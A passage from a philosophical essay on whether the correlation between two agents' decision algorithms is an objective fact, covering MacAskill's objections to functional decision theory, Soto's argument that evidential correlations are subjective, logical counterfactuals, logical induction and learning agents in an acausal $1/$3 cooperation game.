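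MacAskill (2019), in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, objects to jumps of this kind. He imagines a process that merely correlates with someone's choice, and changes it little by little until it is a predictor. He argues that FDT's recommendation must switch at some tiny step. Commenters replied that the best option often switches abruptly. If one of two hotels gets more expensive by imperceptible amounts, at some point you should book the other. At that point, though, the hotels are about equally good, whereas here the dependence itself would jump from 0 to 0.8. Alice could avoid the jump by dividing her credence between the two models. The dependence would then rise smoothly as one model became more plausible, but it would again be a matter of credence.

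### Whether any fact settles which algorithm a machine runs

MacAskill has a more basic objection, which applies even to copies. His argument runs as follows.

1. Under FDT, what an agent should do depends on whether other processes run the same algorithm as she does, or a suitably related one.
2. A physical process runs a particular algorithm only under some interpretation of its inputs and outputs.
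3. No physical fact makes one interpretation correct.
4. So there is no fact about whether two processes run the same algorithm, and what an agent should do under FDT is indeterminate.

He illustrates this with two calculators, an ordinary one and a foreign one that is identical except that it shows a minus sign exactly when the ordinary one doesn't. If the sign means the same thing in that country as it does here, the foreign calculator works out the answer and then outputs its negative, so the two run different algorithms. If people there write positive numbers with the sign and negative numbers without it, the two run the same algorithm in different notation. MacAskill thinks there are only two physical processes here, and no deeper fact about which description is right. He concludes that even when a predictor simulates you, whether you should take one box or both depends on how her simulation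 is interpreted.

MacAskill expects a new problem to arise if we try to solve this one with a theory of when a physical process carries out a computation. Most such theories require only a mapping from physical states to computational states, and there are a great many mappings, so some part of the US economy might happen to count as running Alice's algorithm. She would then have to consider how the economy would differ if she refused to pay Bob.

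In the comments on MacAskill's essay, one reader replies that the calculators are clearly isomorphic, meaning that a fixed rule translates each one's outputs into the other's, so it makes no difference whether we call their algorithms the same. The reader adds that the decision problem determines which features matter. You and your simulation may differ in weight, speed and power consumption, and the simulation may answer in French, but all that matters in Newcomb's problem is whether each answer means one box or two.

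This reply works well for the $1/$3 game. Suppose Bob is a copy of Alice, but someone has crossed the wires between his program and the payment system, so that he sends the money when his program outputs "refuse". You could say that he runs her algorithm with faulty wiring, or that the wiring is part of his algorithm, which therefore differs from hers. Either way, he sends money exactly when Alice does not, and d is −1. Whether Bob pays depends only on whether the money physically moves, so Alice does not need the true interpretation of his program.

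Isomorphism does not rule out the US economy, though, because a sufficiently elaborate rule could translate almost anything into Alice's program. But some interpretations are far simpler than others. You can translate the foreign calculator's display just by swapping the signs, whereas finding Alice's program in the economy would require a long list matching economic events to steps of the program, which you could compile only by running the program yourself. The list could not give Alice any evidence, because anyone who had it would already know what she was going to do. It seems reasonable to ignore interpretations that are as complicated as the computation they are supposed to reveal.

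Simplicity is still not enough to select a single interpretation. Both readings of the foreign calculator are simple, and how simple a description is depends on the language it is written in. The lengths of the shortest descriptions in two programming languages differ by no more than a fixed amount, roughly the length of a program that translates between them. That amount may be trivial compared with the length of the list for the economy, but it can easily exceed the difference in length between two sensible interpretations.

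Another commenter, who defends FDT, argues that we need facts about computation anyway, because whether an organism is suffering depends on which computations are taking place. Someone who denies such facts therefore has to give up a computational theory of mind as well. This makes MacAskill's third premise harder to accept but does not show that it is false. The commenter also notes that Bayesians already regard the probabilities in a decision problem as deeply indeterminate, and suggests that the dependence in FDT may be subjective too. Yudkowsky and Soares could accept this, since they remain agnostic about what computations are. Subjective dependence may be good enough for a decision theory, but an objectivist who accepts it gives up the original reason for appealing to algorithms.

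### Measuring similarity

An objectivist could ask how similar two agents' algorithms are, rather than whether they are the same. An obvious measure is the proportion of inputs on which their outputs agree. Suppose giving always costs $1, Alice's program pays if the gift is worth at least $3 to the recipient, and Bob's pays if it is worth at least $5. Over gifts of 1 to 10 whole dollars, the programs agree in 8 cases out of 10. Over gifts of 1 to 100 dollars, they agree in 98 out of 100. In the $1/$3 game itself, they disagree. To get a single figure, someone has to choose a range of inputs and a weight for each, which is the reference class problem with inputs in place of pairs of agents.

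Two programs can also agree often when d is zero. If they are unrelated and each pays in 95% of cases, they will agree about 90% of the time just because both usually pay.

One could instead compare how the programs work by counting the intermediate steps they share. But this count depends on the level of description, because two programs may have no machine instructions in common and still both estimate the stakes, estimate the other player's likely choice and then compare the options. One could also measure how much extra information one would need to write Bob's program, given Alice's. This amount again depends on the programming language. It would also be tiny if Bob were a copy of Alice with the final answer reversed, even though he would never do what she does.

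Kocurek, discussing how to evaluate logical counterfactuals, doubts that any one similarity ordering or dependency graph would work in every case. He suggests developing orderings for particular applications, perhaps by having artificial agents learn which ones bring them the most utility in typical situations. The same approach could apply to programs, and it may be a good way to build an agent. But developers with different ideas of a typical situation could end up with different measures, and their agents would then disagree about d.

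Some comparisons need no measure of similarity. If a proof shows that two programs agree on the inputs they will actually receive, d is 1 for everyone who knows the proof but not the outputs. If a proof shows that they always do the opposite, d is −1. These cases include many pairs that are not copies, such as equivalent programs with different code, and FDT extends them to identical programs on machines with a known fault rate. Two strangers who merely think in similar ways do need a measure. Alice has to choose some inputs, a level of description or a language before she can put a number on their similarity, and a different choice could move her estimate across 1/3. She can be wrong about the value of the measure she chooses, but nothing in the two programs determines which measure she should use.

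## The argument that there is no correct correlation to find

If nothing in the two programs determines how Alice should measure their similarity, she could try several measures and keep the ones that best predict other programs. Martín Soto (2024) argues in *Evidential Correlations are Subjective, and it might be a problem* that this may not work, because Alice never gets to test much of what she has to predict.

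In Soto's setting, Alice and Bob can read each other's source code, but the programs are about equally complex, so neither can easily work out what the other will do. They have to rely on clues, such as a shared structure or training process. Alice might notice that Bob's program refuses by default whenever it hits an error, which would make her slightly more confident that he will refuse.

### From conditional beliefs to lasting disagreement

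Applied to the $1/$3 game, Soto's argument has five premises.

1. To cooperate with Bob, Alice needs two conditional beliefs: how likely his program is to output "pay" if hers outputs "pay", and how likely it is to do so if hers outputs "refuse".
2. Her program will in fact give only one of these outputs, so one of the two beliefs is about a logical counterfactual.
3. Alice can only check the belief whose condition comes true.
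4. Two agents can therefore be equally good at predicting mathematical facts, including what programs output, and still disagree about the conditions that don't come true.
5. Such disagreements can decide whether the agents cooperate.

Soto concludes that agents may keep disagreeing about a correlation, and so miss out on cooperation, however much mathematics they learn. He also concludes that neither agent has to be wrong, because there is no correct value to find. The five premises are not enough to establish this second conclusion, because they concern what agents can check. A question can have an answer that nobody can check, such as how many hairs Caesar had on his head.

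Soto separates two worries. The weak one is that agents may disagree about checkable facts. For example, Bob might be wrongly confident that Alice's program refuses no matter what. This is like ignorance of the physical world, and Soto expects powerful agents to overcome it, because one of them is mistaken and will eventually see a prediction fail.

The stronger worry is that agents may agree on every checkable fact and still represent those facts differently. Each agent predicts mathematics with a collection of heuristics that have worked in the past. Two collections can do equally well on every question that gets tested and still disagree on the rest, just as two curves can pass through the same ten data points and diverge between them. Soto compares beliefs about counterfactuals to fumes, a by-product of a machine whose purpose is to predict mathematics.

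This gives him a fairly narrow sense of "subjective". A class of predictions is subjective if "there is no ground truth against which to check all predictions in this class", so the predictions depend on features of the agent that selection may not shape very strongly. He considers the familiar point that all probabilities are subjective useless here, because the world selects for agents with good probabilities. An agent that gives a 90% chance of rain on days that mostly stay dry will do badly. Mathematics isn't subjective in his sense either, since anyone can in principle check a theorem.

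### A commitment that Alice never makes

Soto's main example is a commitment that looks likely to encourage cooperation. Alice wonders how Bob would react if he learned that her program included it, which he could do just by thinking about her code. Her heuristics have picked up regularities in Bob's program that suggest he would react badly, so she does not make the commitment. Meanwhile, Bob considers the same possibility and concludes that he would reciprocate. He is surprised that Alice has not committed, and they fail to cooperate.

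Soto gives no numbers, but suppose the commitment is to pay in the $1/$3 game and Alice will refuse to pay if she doesn't make it.

| | Chance that Bob pays if Alice commits | Chance that Bob pays if she does not | Value to Alice of committing | Value to Alice of not committing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **By Alice's estimates** | 20% | 30% | −$0.40 | $0.90 |
| **By Bob's estimates** | 90% | 10% | $1.70 | $0.30 |

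Alice does not commit, Bob refuses, and both get nothing. If Bob was right about himself, they would probably have had $2 each if Alice had committed. His refusal is unsurprising on either set of estimates. They disagreed about how he would respond to a commitment, and Alice never made one, so they could play this way indefinitely without either of them getting any evidence that they were wrong.

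The same thing can happen after a commitment. In a variant, Alice has already committed to cooperate with any agent that performs a certain manoeuvre. She has tried to make the commitment as easy to understand as possible, but she judged that by her own heuristics. Bob uses different heuristics and concludes that the manoeuvre would make her more likely to defect, so he does not perform it, and again neither finds out who was right.

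These examples show how a disagreement can last, but they are less convincing as cases where no fact could settle it. Suppose Bob's program takes Alice's code as an input. Someone could then give it a version of her code that includes the commitment and see what it does. This doesn't require supposing anything impossible, because a program's output on a different input is an ordinary mathematical fact. Alice may be unable to run the test, particularly if Bob's program tries to simulate hers, but her 20% could still be a bad estimate of something real.

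Jessica Taylor and Abram Demski discussed a related question in the comments on Taylor's *Two Alternatives to Logical Counterfactuals*. Demski worried that treating an agent as a function from observations to acts already assumes facts about what it would have done if it had observed something else. Taylor replied that if the observation is a sensory input, the function's output for that input is a logical fact, not a logical counterfactual. She accepted his point for observations that are themselves facts of logic. Bob is in that case if he learns of the commitment only by reasoning about code he already has. In the original game he receives nothing from Alice, so there is no input to change.

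No full reply to Soto seems to have appeared in 2025 or 2026. The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR), a group that studies conflict between AI systems, cites his essay in *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (2026). The agenda says that its assumptions about "beliefs and verifiable counterfactuals" may turn out to be dubious, but it does not argue the point either way.

The fifth premise is true of only some disagreements. If Alice puts d at 0.5 and Bob puts it at 0.4, both should pay in the $1/$3 game, whether or not either number is correct. Their disagreement would matter if the threshold of 1/3 lay between their estimates.

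### Whether an untested conditional can be true

Soto argues that there is no correct value by contrasting mathematics with physics. To work out what would have happened if a quantum event had gone the other way, you can change the event, keep the mathematics and calculate the result. You can't do the same to find out whether Fermat's Last Theorem would be true if the second digit of π were a 9. The digit isn't a 9, so supposing that it is casts doubt on the mathematics you would use for the calculation. If you had seen a proof that a 9 there would make the theorem false, you would answer "false". Otherwise you might fall back on 50%. Soto sees no privileged answer to how much of the mathematics you should keep.

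The same difficulty affects Alice and Bob. Suppose Alice's program in fact outputs "refuse", and we ask what Bob's would output if hers output "pay". If we hold fixed Bob's code and everything that follows from it, his output stays the same. If we instead hold fixed the fact that both programs get their answer from the same subroutine, his output changes with hers. Either way, we keep some mathematical truths and give up others.

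But ordinary counterfactuals have a similar problem, which Nelson Goodman raised in the 1940s. "If I had struck this match, it would have lit" is true if we keep the fact that the match was dry and drop the fact that it did not light, but it is hard to say in general which facts to keep. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes rival accounts of when counterfactuals are true, including analyses based on conditional probability and on causal models. Most people still think the statement about the match is true, even if nobody ever strikes the match. So neither the missing test nor the need to choose which facts to keep is enough to show that a conditional has no truth value.

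Logical counterfactuals are harder still. On the possible-worlds approach in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Counterfactuals*, a condition that holds in no possible world leads to a contradiction, and anything follows from a contradiction. So if Alice's program cannot output "pay", it is true both that Bob would have paid if it had done so and that he would have refused. A realist about logical counterfactuals needs another account, and Taylor thinks there is a strong obstacle to ever having a satisfactory one.

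Taylor considers a robot that learns its source code is A and then takes action X. Later it simulates A and finds that A outputs X in that situation. The robot still holds that it could have taken action Y, but then A would have had to output Y, which is impossible. She offers two ways to avoid this contradiction.

One is counterfactual nonrealism, on which there is no fact about what would have happened if the robot had acted differently, only the actions it takes and the observations it gets. Before acting, it doesn't know what it will do, so it can work out what follows from each action. Once it knows that it took X and not Y, any statement of the form "if I take Y, then Q" is trivially true, because in ordinary logic such a statement is false only when the robot takes Y and Q is false. This is close to Soto's view, but Taylor's agents disagree about an act because they have worked out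 different things, which makes it hard for one agent to evaluate another's choice. Soto's agents may disagree even if they predict mathematics equally well.

Taylor's other proposal, which she preferred when she wrote the essay, is that if the robot had taken Y, its source code would have been something other than A. This avoids supposing that a program gives an output it can't give. The proposal resembles Schwarz's suggestion that Alice suppose she is the kind of agent who refuses, but Taylor also considers what must have happened earlier. If the code had been different, the programmers must have written different code, and there must have been some reason why they did. Whether Bob would also have acted differently depends on that reason. If the same team wrote both programs and had decided to make them more generous, Bob would probably pay too, but if Alice's program would have paid only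 because of a typing error, Bob's output would be unaffected.

Demski objected that the most probable world in which an agent acts differently may be a very strange one. Suppose an agent has always received 10 for going left and would get 5 for going right. Perhaps its program would go right, despite that history, only in a world where going right pays 100. The agent might then go right because going right pays well in that other world. Taylor has since said that this approach works less well than she thought. It gives Alice a possible world to reason about, but she still has to choose which one, and her choice affects d.

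### Conditional credences and counterfactuals

The discussion so far has followed Soto in treating Alice's conditional beliefs as beliefs about counterfactuals, but the two can differ. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Counterfactuals* contrasts the philosopher Ernest Adams's claim that Kennedy would be alive today if Oswald hadn't shot him with his claim that Kennedy is alive today if Oswald didn't shoot him. Adams considered only the first justified. We know that Kennedy is dead, so if Oswald didn't shoot him, presumably somebody else did.

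You evaluate the second claim by adding a supposition to what you already know. You do the same when you condition a credence, and d is a difference between conditional credences. Fernandes argues in *The Branchpoint Proposal and the Role of Counterfactuals* that we should distinguish the counterfactuals we use when we want to control something from those we use to reason about evidence. Adams went further and denied that conditionals are true or false. On his view, Alice's conditional belief could be well or badly supported even if there is no counterfactual fact for it to match.

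Soto says he gets his counterfactuals by conditioning, because his Alice follows EDT. This limits how far two good predictors can disagree. Alice's probability that Bob pays if she pays is her probability that both pay, divided by her probability that she pays. Both are credences about what the programs output, which is checkable. If two agents have the same credences about every combination of outputs, and neither rules out either of Alice's options, they must have the same d. So the stronger worry cannot arise in its pure form for d, because the agents have to disagree at least slightly about checkable facts.

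A slight disagreement can be enough, though. Suppose two forecasters both think that Alice is only 1% likely to pay.

| | Both pay | Only Alice pays | Only Bob pays | Neither pays | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **First forecaster** | 0.8% | 0.2% | 9.9% | 89.1% | 0.7 |
| **Second forecaster** | 0.1% | 0.9% | 9.9% | 89.1% | 0 |

The two forecasters never differ by more than 0.7 percentage points about any outcome, but Alice should pay according to the first forecaster's probabilities and refuse according to the second's. Both expect her to refuse. If she does, they will have given exactly the same probability to whatever Bob does, and no way of scoring their forecasts can distinguish them. If Alice shares the second forecaster's probabilities, she will refuse and never get the evidence that might have changed her mind.

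The disagreement is much easier to detect when Alice's choice is uncertain. Suppose two forecasters think that Alice and Bob are each 50% likely to pay, but one puts d at 0.5 and the other puts it at 0.1. The first gives a probability of 37.5% to both paying, and the second gives 27.5%. They also differ by ten points about each of the other three outcomes, so a long run of comparable pairs would show which forecaster was closer. Soto's argument is therefore strongest when an agent is nearly certain not to take one of the acts.

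### Demski's coherence constraints

Demski's *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* (2021) sets out a "subjective theory of counterfactuals" that starts from an analogy with probability. People worked out the laws of probability, such as that the chances of rain and no rain add up to 1, without needing to know the objectively correct probability of rain. Demski suggests that we should likewise stop looking for the correct logical counterfactuals and ask which constraints any rational set of them must satisfy.

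The main constraint in the most permissive version is that if B would lead to A, and B is true, then A must be true. An agent can therefore refute a belief about an act by taking the act and seeing what happens, but the constraint does not restrict what she believes about acts she doesn't take.

Demski uses a repeated version of Newcomb's problem to show what can go wrong. The small box holds $1, and the large one holds $10 if a perfect predictor expects the agent to take only the large box. On a physical hypothesis, the contents don't depend on what the agent does, so taking both boxes always gets $1 more. On a logical hypothesis, taking one box gets $10 and taking both gets $1. Suppose the agent is 50% likely to take one box, and does so.

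| | One box, before the choice | Both boxes, before the choice | One box, afterwards | Both boxes, afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Physical hypothesis** | $5 | $6 | $10 | $11 |
| **Logical hypothesis** | $10 | $1 | $10 | $1 |

The agent gets $10, as the logical hypothesis predicted, but if she mainly believes the physical hypothesis, she just concludes that she would have got $11 by taking both boxes. She never finds out what taking both would have paid that time, so the belief can last forever. Demski imagines a market in which traders bet on each counterfactual. Anyone in that market who bet that taking both boxes would pay $1 has probably lost their money for good.

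The result is different if the bets are conditional, so that the market refunds them when the condition is false. If the agent takes one box, traders who expected $10 beat those who expected $5. If she takes both, she gets $1, and traders who expected $1 beat those who expected $6. The logical hypothesis wins either way, without anyone having to say what the other act would have paid. This works only while the choice is uncertain. If everyone knows that the agent will take both boxes, both hypotheses predict $1, and they differ only about the act she won't take.

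Demski rejects the permissive theory. He claims that if an agent's counterfactual expectations differ from her conditional ones, he can construct a Dutch book against her, a set of bets that she accepts one by one but that together guarantee a loss. He concludes that the two should be equal in real situations. But he does not think that agents should calculate one from the other. In a problem called Troll Bridge, an agent that does so can prove that crossing a safe bridge would be disastrous, so it never crosses. When he wrote the essay, Demski had not yet constructed a theory that met both requirements.

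Even if he is right, the constraint applies only within one agent. It would be incoherent for Alice to use 0.5 as her conditional figure and 0.1 as her counterfactual one, but the constraint doesn't determine whether she should agree with Bob, whose 0.1 can be just as coherent as her 0.5.

### What success on tested cases can support

Agents can also learn from other cases, so coherence is not the only standard. Before Alice decides, she doesn't know which condition will come true, so she uses the same heuristics to think about both. If those heuristics keep succeeding on the conditions that come true, that seems to be some reason to trust them on the ones that don't. Soto acknowledges that these tests shape the heuristics, but he doubts whether they are enough, since each choice tests only one of the many conditionals an agent may need an opinion about.

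Medical researchers often rely on tests of this kind. In a trial, each patient gets either the drug or a placebo, and no doctor sees how the same patient would have done on the other. The trial can still show whether the drug works, because random assignment makes the two groups likely to be alike. We trust what it suggests about the treatment each patient didn't get because we have reason to think the untested cases resemble the tested ones.

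Alice usually chooses by her heuristics rather than at random, paying only when they give a high d, so the partners she pays differ systematically from those she refuses. Suppose one of her heuristics is that programs written in a different language from hers never reason as she does. She refuses all of them, and about 10% pay her anyway. This confirms her estimate of how often they pay when she refuses, but she still can't tell whether they would also pay 10% of the time if she paid, which would make d zero, or 80% of the time, which would make it 0.7. Even if the heuristic does well in her other games, she can test it here only by paying some of these partners, and by her own estimates each payment would just lose her a dollar.

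## Whether agents that learn would come to agree

Whether agents would come to agree about a correlation is a separate question from whether it has a correct value. They might agree even if no value is correct, just as drivers in one country all keep to the same side of the road although neither side is the true one. If learning led every capable agent to the same conditional beliefs, Alice and Bob could cooperate as easily as if d were a physical constant. There could also be a correct value that agents never find.

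### A market in mathematical statements

Much of what we know about agreement between learning agents comes from a model of an idealised reasoner called a logical inductor. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) describes how to assign probabilities to statements that nobody has yet proved or refuted. A logical inductor works like a market that opens once a day.

1. Every statement in a formal language has a share, which is worth $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false. One such statement is that Alice's program outputs "pay" in round 40.
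2. A slow process of deduction publishes theorems, with more of them each day.
3. Traders place orders. Each trader is a program that looks at the prices so far and decides what to buy and sell. It gets more computing time every day, but only within a polynomial limit.
4. The inductor pools a growing number of these traders, each with a limited budget, and finds prices at which the pool can make almost no money. Those prices are its probabilities for the day.

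A trader exploits the market if its possible losses stay limited while its possible gains grow without limit. For example, if the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stayed at 50 cents, a trader could buy a share every day and make 50 cents on each once the proof appeared. *Logical Induction* defines a logical inductor as any sequence of prices that no efficient trader can exploit. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), a shorter treatment, calls this a partial solution to the problem of reasoning without knowing all the consequences of what one knows.

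*Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (2024) points out that a market that paid only on proof would just estimate whether statements are provable. A logical inductor instead values shares in statements before they are proved or disproved, under every combination of true and false statements that the theorems proved so far allow. For example, once someone has proved that two statements can't both be true, one share in each is worth at most $1 in total.

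### What the convergence theorem guarantees

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the price of every statement settles to a limit. If a price kept swinging between 40 and 60 cents, a trader could buy low and sell high forever. In the limit, provable statements have a price of $1 and refutable ones $0. Two logical inductors with the same axioms will therefore end up agreeing about what Alice's and Bob's programs output, however different their starting points.

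This agreement comes too late to help Alice, who needs a value for d while she is still uncertain. Once the prices of both outputs have reached 0 or 1, no correlation is left, just as there was none for the observer who knew both programs completely. The theorem guarantees very little about any particular day. If you set all of a logical inductor's prices to zero on day 23, it is still a logical inductor. No one can calculate how long to wait, either. A computable rule that named, for each provable statement, a day after which its price stays close to 1 would let us decide which statements are provable, and no method can do that.

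The results are more useful when Alice and Bob play many rounds. Suppose their choices match in 90% of rounds, and no efficient method can pick out in advance the rounds where matches are more common. Then the probability that every logical inductor assigns to a match in the next round approaches 90%, even if nobody has computed the outputs. In the same way, a logical inductor learns to assign a 10% probability to a remote decimal digit of π being 7.

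If each of the four combinations of choices had a stable frequency of this kind, and Alice paid in a steady share of the rounds, all logical inductors would converge on the same d. But if the share of rounds in which she pays shrinks towards zero, two inductors can end up with nearly identical prices and very different values of d, like the forecasters who were both almost sure she would refuse.

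### Bets that pay nothing either way

The way a conditional bet works shows why the market fails to correct this. Suppose a share in "Alice pays" costs 10 cents and a share in "both pay" costs 2 cents, so the market's probability that Bob pays if Alice pays is 0.2. A trader who thinks this is too low buys one share in "both pay" for 2 cents and sells a fifth of a share in "Alice pays" for 2 cents, so the bet costs nothing to place.

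| | Share in "both pay" | Fifth of a share sold in "Alice pays" | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Both pay** | $1.00 | −$0.20 | $0.80 |
| **Only Alice pays** | $0 | −$0.20 | −$0.20 |
| **Alice refuses** | $0 | $0 | $0 |

As long as Alice refuses to pay, traders earn nothing from good predictions of what Bob does when she pays, and lose nothing from bad ones. Traders gain influence over prices by making money, so good predictions about this case give a trader no more influence than bad ones.

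*Logical Induction* proves that conditioning all the prices on a statement gives another logical inductor, for the original axioms plus that statement. But if Alice's program in fact refuses, adding "Alice pays" makes the axioms contradictory, and the theorem guarantees nothing. If the price of "Alice pays" is exactly zero, Garrabrant and colleagues set every probability conditional on it to 1, which they call nonstandard but convenient.

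### An agent that never pays

Suppose Alice plays the $1/$3 game once a day, each time with a new partner from the same developer, and then sees what the partner did. She considers two hypotheses about these partners, and her own choice gives her no evidence about which is right.

| | Partner pays if she pays | Partner pays if she refuses | Value of paying | Value of refusing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
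| **Unrelated partners** | 10% | 10% | −$0.70 | $0.30 |
| **Related partners** | 70% | 10% | $1.10 | $0.30 |

She is 99% sure that her partners are unrelated, so her d is 0.006, effectively zero, and she refuses to pay. Both hypotheses predict that about one partner in ten will pay her anyway, so after 10,000 days and about a thousand payments, she will still be 99% sure that her partners are unrelated. If they are related, she will have given up 80 cents a day by refusing.

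Soto thinks logical inductors can behave like this. He writes that some starting distributions over traders can leave them stuck in non-cooperation forever, even while their beliefs about mathematics become arbitrarily good.

Alice could escape if she planned ahead. With 10,000 days to go, a 1% chance of an extra 80 cents a day is worth about $80, and a few experimental payments would cost only about a dollar each. But if she takes the act with the higher expected value each day, she has no reason to experiment. And in a single game with a distant stranger, she would never see the result or have a later round in which to use it.

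### Forced exploration

Programmers often deal with this problem by making an agent occasionally try an act that seems worse. Suppose the developer builds the same list of pseudorandom numbers into every program in the family, and the list makes Alice pay on 1% of days. If her partners are related, they use the list too, and the 70% figure for related partners applies on those days.

Alice multiplies her odds on the "related" hypothesis by seven each time a partner pays on such a day (70% against 10%), and divides them by three each time a partner refuses (30% against 90%). She starts at odds of 1 to 99, and d passes 1/3 when her credence in the hypothesis passes 5/9. If the partners are related, that typically takes about five forced payments, or 500 days. If she were forced to pay only once in 10,000 days, it would take well over a century.

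If the partners are unrelated, every forced payment costs Alice a dollar compared with refusing. At the 1% rate, that averages a cent a day for as long as she explores. Soto adds that exploration can end a good arrangement between agents, because a random refusal may lead the other agent to start refusing.

The shared list matters. Suppose instead that Alice and Bob are exact copies who both currently refuse, and that each has a private random device that makes it pay on 1% of days. Bob then pays 1% of the time whether Alice pays or refuses, so the record gives a d of zero, although their choices would match perfectly if they both acted on their reasoning. More data would only make Alice more confident in zero, which is the wrong answer to the question she is asking.

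Randomising an act cuts its link to whatever usually leads to it, which is useful in a drug trial. But Alice's payment has no effect on Bob's side, so if she experiments by randomising privately, she will find no link in any acausal game, even between copies. To apply EDT, she needs to know what deciding to pay is evidence of. If she pays only when her randomising device makes her, a logical inductor's conditional prices will reflect the device's payments, not the ones she might choose to make.

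### Beliefs that make themselves true

Alice's expectations about herself can also keep her refusing. Demski's writing on fixed-point decision theory (FixDT) covers cases where an agent's beliefs affect what happens, such as a bank run. If depositors trust a forecaster, a forecast that the bank will fail may turn out to be correct, and so may a forecast that it will survive.

In FixDT, an agent's belief is a rule that takes the probabilities she might adopt and returns the probabilities that would be accurate if she adopted them. She may adopt only fixed points, which are probabilities that the rule returns unchanged. If there are several, she picks the one with the highest expected utility.

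Suppose Alice and Bob are copies, and p is the probability they adopt for both of them paying. The true rule is that both pay if p is above 0.5 and both refuse if it is below. Leaving aside the borderline, the fixed points are 1, which gives each of them $2, and 0, which gives them nothing. Now suppose Alice assigns 20% probability to the true rule and 80% to a false one that always returns half of p. At p = 1, the true rule returns 1 and the false one returns 0.5, so the weighted average is 0.6. This means p = 1 is not a fixed point of her combined beliefs, and only p = 0 is left. She adopts it, and both refuse. The two rules make the same prediction at p = 0, so she never gets a reason to trust the false one less.

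Demski presents this as a reason for pessimism, not as a proof that agents can't escape the problem by learning. He thinks agents can learn fixed points that are attractors, where small departures tend to correct themselves. But a terrible outcome may be an attractor, and small departures from a wonderful one may grow.

One reader objected that we will also never find out whether doing a handstand with a burning banknote between one's toes creates utopia, and nobody thinks this is a flaw in how we learn. Demski agreed that the cases are analogous and said that this may just be how things are, meaning that any learner has to leave most possibilities untested. But the comparison should not reassure Alice much, because she has no reason to expect anything from the handstand, whereas a partner who reasons as she does is an ordinary possibility that could be worth $2 a round.

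### Learners that must test promising hypotheses

*A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) proposes a standard for learners that rules out Alice's complacency. The agent faces a series of decisions and sees only the reward for the option she takes. The theory does not define what rewards the other options would have given. Each hypothesis pairs a recommended act with a promised reward, and the agent makes her own estimate of the reward she will get. The standard has two requirements.

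- In the long run, her estimates must not exceed her actual rewards on average.
- If a hypothesis keeps promising more than she estimates, she has to keep testing it by following its recommendation. She may go on rejecting it only if its results in those tests fall further and further behind its promises.

One way to build such an agent is to auction each decision among hypotheses, each of which bids the reward it predicts. The highest bidder chooses the act, pays its bid and collects the actual reward. Hypotheses that predict too much reward run out of money.

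If Alice never pays, she does not meet this standard. A hypothesis that recommends paying and promises $1 exceeds her estimate of 30 cents, so she would have to test it. If her partners paid 70% of the time in those tests, she would average $1.10 and could not keep rejecting the hypothesis.

Exact copies do even better because they always act alike, so each gets $2 whenever it pays. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that if an agent can identify an option that guarantees a certain reward whenever she takes it, her average reward will eventually be at least that high. Copies will therefore learn to pay in nearly every round. Both run the same auction and test the same hypotheses at the same time, so the link between them is not hidden as it was when they used private random devices. Oesterheld and colleagues note that choosing by a logical inductor's expected utilities causes problems with acts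 the agent does not take. Randomising would fix this, but they do not want to make it a requirement of rationality.

For two learners who are not copies, they prove a folk theorem, the usual name in game theory for a result showing that a great many outcomes are possible. In the $1/$3 game, an agent can secure $0 by refusing. For any pattern of play that gives both agents more than $0 on average, there are two learners who meet the standard and whose play converges to that pattern, or as close to it as you like. Both might nearly always pay, or both might nearly always refuse. Bob might pay every time while Alice pays half the time, which gives her an average of $2.50 and him $0.50. The only guarantee is that neither averages less than $0.

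This result is still notable because several standard learning methods always end in defection in the prisoner's dilemma. It does not depend on reciprocity, since these learners optimize only for the current round's reward.

So many outcomes are stable because a test's result depends on what the other agent does in the same round. Suppose Alice and Bob nearly always pay, which earns them $2 each. For this to last, hypotheses that predict more than $2 for Alice if she refuses must fail their tests, which requires Bob to refuse in at least a third of the rounds in which she tests them. Otherwise she averages more than $2 and switches to refusing. Now suppose they nearly always refuse. For this to last, hypotheses that predict more than $0 for Alice if she pays must fail, so Bob can pay in at most a third of those tests. Cooperation therefore lasts only if d is at least about 1/3 in the rounds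 they actually play, and refusal lasts only if d is at most about 1/3. This is the threshold from the original game, but d now depends partly on how the two agents' tests happened to coincide, so two strangers could learn their way to either side of it without making any mistake.

### Whether powerful agents would converge

Neither theory shows that agents who have never interacted would assign each other the same d, so the case for convergence depends on how agents acquire their heuristics. Soto considers whether a small core of heuristics might be the most efficient way to predict mathematics. If so, any sufficiently intelligent agent would find it and then use it for counterfactuals too. He doubts that one core could cover all of mathematics, and expects more complex heuristics to keep improving on simpler ones. But a core that works up to some level of complexity may be enough for agents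 to agree, if that level includes the relevant facts about how other agents decide. Some beliefs already look like part of such a core, such as the belief that a near-copy of yourself will probably do what you do.

Selection might also favour agents who can coordinate. Groups whose members think about counterfactuals in the same way may waste fewer opportunities, which would make them more likely to survive. This argument is weaker for acausal cooperation, because such selection acts mainly on agents who meet, and the habits that help them coordinate with neighbours may not help with strangers they can never observe.

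Agents that learn may not come to agree, because the number of counterfactuals can grow much faster than the number of observations. Suppose Alice describes other programs by ten yes-or-no features. There are then 1,024 kinds of program, so 10,000 observations would give her about ten of each kind. With twenty features there are more than a million kinds, and she would have about one observation for every hundred kinds. She would have to fill the gaps by generalising, and agents with different heuristics may generalise differently. More experience may not solve this, because by the time an agent has reasoned long enough to judge a subtle correlation, it may have worked out one of the outputs, which removes the correlation.

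Agents who are far apart also learn from different examples, even though they share the same mathematics. If Alice has mostly dealt with programs closely related to her own and Bob mostly with unrelated ones, she may learn to expect a high d from a partner with a familiar structure, while he may learn to expect a low one. Both could be right about the programs around them, but they will disagree when they think about each other, and neither will see the evidence that persuaded the other.

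When the gains from cooperation are large, agents' estimates of the correlation would only need to converge roughly. If cooperation is worthwhile at any correlation above 1/100, for example, estimates of 0.5 and 0.1 are both high enough.

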